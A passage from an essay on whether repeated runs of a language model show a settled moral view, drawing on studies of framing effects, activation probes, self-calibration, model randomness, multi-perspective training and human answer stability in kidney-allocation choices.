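| A slight leaning | 60% | 0.6% |
| No leaning | 50% | 0.2% |

Ten agreeing runs are about 300 times as likely if the model has a settled view as if it has no leaning. But they are about 1.5 times as likely if it is following a script as if it has a settled view, because a script is even more regular. A habit of refusing, or greedy decoding, would produce agreement just as easily. Telling these explanations apart requires tests where they predict different answers, such as unfamiliar cases, changes of framing and choices that carry consequences.

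Changing the framing can reveal that a stable answer depends on the prompt. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported having experiences in 0% to 2% of runs under the control prompts, and in 100% after a prompt that led them to attend to their own processing. Someone who repeated only one of these prompts would have found almost perfect stability, but their conclusion would have depended on which prompt they chose.

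*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) measured such shifts against the ordinary spread of answers. Framing alone moved the average self-report by 3.3 standard deviations in Claude Opus 4.5, 1.9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9 in GPT-5.1. A control condition produced no measurable change in Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1. The paper concludes that a claim such as "our AI reports being content" deserves scepticism unless it passes tests of this kind.

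Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several open-weight models denied being sentient when asked many questions about it. Classifiers that read the models' activations for signs of truth and falsehood gave no indication that the denials were lies. This is stronger evidence than repeated denials alone. However, Herrmann and Levinstein had found that two of the published methods the researchers drew on were unreliable on negated sentences.

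### When a split could be a view

Instability also has innocent explanations. A person can think the footbridge push is slightly more likely to be permissible than not, and a model could in principle hold the same view. But a model that answers "permissible" in 60 of 100 runs could have reported that 60–40 split in any one of them. The table compares three ways a model's verdicts and stated confidence could be related.

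| What the model does on each run | Runs with the verdict "permissible" | Average stated probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| States 60% and gives the likelier verdict | 100% | 60% |
| States 60% and picks a verdict at random in that proportion | 60% | 60% |
| Reaches either verdict and states 90% confidence in it | 60% | 58% |

The model in the first row gives the same verdict on every run even though it is undecided. In the last row, the model expresses high confidence on every run but often reverses its verdict. Its average over many runs is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, close to the 0.6 frequency of its more common verdict, but a user who asks once sees only a confident answer. An unstable verdict matters less if the model also reports how close the decision was.

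Although a moral question has no answer key, there is one for the question of what the model will say next time. Let q be the probability that a run gives for another run saying "permissible", and f the real frequency. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is then on average

$$f(1-q)^2 + (1-f)\,q^2$$

which is lowest when q equals f. With f at 0.6, a model that always states 60% has an average penalty of 0.24, and one that always states 50% has 0.25. The overconfident model averages 0.39 if its confidence in each verdict doubles as its forecast. It would predict its own behaviour better by never committing itself.

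For this test, the researcher would have to ask the model directly what share of fresh runs would reach each verdict. A stated confidence does not answer that question, because "I am 90% sure that pushing him is wrong" is a claim about the push, and a model could make it while expecting other runs to disagree. Questions about fresh runs would suit the training that Perez and Long propose, in which models practise on questions about themselves with known answers in the hope that they learn to report other internal states accurately.

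An answer that a model gives in 60 runs out of 100 may not reflect 60% belief. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using frequency in place of stated confidence. The researchers told models to draw one value from a stated distribution and repeated the request in independent calls. The models' reasoning showed a good understanding of the distributions, but the values they produced did not follow those distributions.

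In one test, the model was a security agent that had to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, three Gemini models each inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who knew the pattern would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time. Inspecting all four equally often would have limited the attacker to 75%. Switching off thinking did not help; with it off, Qwen3 chose 42 every time it was asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Changing the temperature did not fix the problem either.

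A model that internally represents a 60–40 balance could therefore give the same verdict in nearly every run, and verdicts that split 60–40 could come from a different internal balance. Part of this distortion may arise late in training. When choosing a digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning, the thinking version of OLMo3-7B put 69% of its probability on a single digit, while the base model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%.

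However, Gu and colleagues asked for random draws rather than the judgments that moral questions require. A model that weighed the considerations the same way on every run would have no reason to alternate between verdicts. The study shows that a run frequency need not match a degree of belief. It does not show how they are related on moral questions, so the safest use of a run frequency is to predict the model's next answer.

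A frequency also doesn't measure how easily new evidence would shift the model's answers. Perez and Long call resistance to new evidence resilience and distinguish it from confidence. A person who gives a fair die a 16.7% chance of landing on 1 has low confidence in that result, but little evidence would change the estimate. A 60–40 split on the footbridge case might be just as firm, or one extra sentence in the prompt might turn it into 95–5. A researcher could test this by adding arguments on each side and repeating the runs.

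### Several views in one answer

Some researchers want models to give varied answers to contested questions. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that such questions have several valid answers, depending on one's perspective. They note that training on problems with one checkable answer tends to make a model's output less varied. On this view, a model that always gives the same opinion may be omitting other reasonable ones.

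The MultiRole-R1 method teaches a model to include several perspectives in one chain of reasoning. The model first names roles likely to disagree about a question. It reasons from each role several times, and the researchers keep the role's most frequent answer. They join the reasoning of three roles into one chain, fine-tune the model on 2,700 examples, then apply reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and varied text. On a set of survey questions about global opinion, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 32.6% with a simple reasoning prompt to 49.1% with MultiRole-R1.

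The reward for variety contributed little of that gain. The same training without it reached 47.2% on the opinion questions and scored higher on an ethics benchmark (69.5% compared with 66.8%). The diversity score measures features of the text, such as vocabulary and structure, rather than how much the verdicts differ between runs.

The method also does not support verdicts that change by chance. Wang, Fan and colleagues chose roles because they did not want merely random variation, and they used voting to make each role's answer consistent. Readers can see why the answers differ because each belongs to a stated perspective.

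Giving several views in one answer is very different in practice from giving a different view in each run. Two models might both lean 60–40 towards allowing the push. One explains both positions every time and rates one slightly stronger, while the other gives 60% of its users only the case for the push and the rest only the case against it. The public as a whole would get the same mix of opinion from both models, but each user of the second would see only one side. A user who asked the second model twice would see both sides only 48% of the time.

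If millions of people consult the same system, a single repeated verdict could narrow public opinion, and the second model's varied answers might reduce that risk. But the first model can also keep both positions in circulation, and it tells users that the other position exists. It can't do this on a form that accepts only yes or no, which is a reason for researchers to allow a third option or ask for a probability.

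### How often people change their moral answers

People do not always repeat their moral verdicts either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependants, alcohol use and the years of life they stood to gain. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The 60 comparisons in each session included the same six twice, with the order of the patients and features shuffled.

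On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answering at random would have produced a rate of about 34% to 38% over six to ten repeats. People were steadier when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when the features favoured different patients. Longer deliberation was associated with slightly lower stability, though harder choices may have caused both. An earlier kidney study cited by Keswani and colleagues had fewer than 50 participants.

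The researchers also estimated how each person weighed the eight features in each session. Of the 404 people, 55 were in the less stable half for their answers to repeated comparisons but in the more stable half for their estimated decision rules. These people seem to have weighed the features fairly steadily while their verdicts on particular pairs varied. A model could likewise have fairly stable priorities and still give different verdicts on close cases.

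Anthropic's flip rate and the kidney study's instability both measure departures from the usual answer, so the two can be compared, and Mythos Preview's 8% falls within the range for people. This does not show that the model is as steady as a person, because the questions were different. The people were also a selected group, because only 404 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions. Giving a model the same six comparisons with the same shuffling would be a much fairer test.

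People change their answers about kidney allocation one time in ten, but few would say they therefore have no moral views on it. The same rate in a model is not enough to show that it has no view.

But people and models change their answers for different reasons. A person may reflect between sessions and reach a better answer, or may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that only changes that come from reflection should influence an AI system that learns from people's choices, but they often cannot tell the two kinds apart from their data. People can also improve with practice. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026) reanalysed data from 100 people who solved 64 logic problems twice, a week apart. Performance often improved on the retest, although individuals kept their characteristic patterns of response. A model learns nothing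 between fresh runs, so there is no more reason to treat its later answer as its considered opinion than its earlier one.

The pattern of inconsistency may also matter more than the amount. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare* suggests that models' preferences are inconsistent in ways that people's are not, and calls for a systematic test. Such a test could show whether people's answers would shift as much as Mythos Preview's when a question mentions who is asking. One similarity so far is that both people and models tend to change their answers mostly on close cases.

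### Reading one verdict, ten verdicts and a split

A single verdict shows that the model can reach that conclusion from that prompt. Statistically, it rules out little except that the verdict appears in fewer than 5% of runs. The model's stated confidence adds little unless someone has compared such statements with repeated runs. The reasons it gives may still be useful, because a reader can judge an argument without knowing whether the model holds the view being argued for.

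If ten runs give the same verdict, the eleventh probably will too. A verdict that appeared in fewer than 74% of runs would come up ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. The answer is therefore probably not an accident of one chain of reasoning, but it could still come from a trained script or a consistent bias. The stated rationale may also vary even when the verdict doesn't. Someone would learn more from ten more runs by changing the wording, reversing the options and asking about a related case than by repeating the same prompt.

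If a model gives one verdict in six runs and the other in four, neither verdict alone represents its view. The six-run verdict may not even be the more common one, because its underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The next step is to ask the model, in several fresh conversations, how strong it finds each side. If it describes a similar balance each time and gives reasons for both sides, that is some evidence of a stable but undecided view. If it confidently defends one side in some conversations and the other side in the rest, the reader has two arguments to consider but no good evidence that the model has a settled view.
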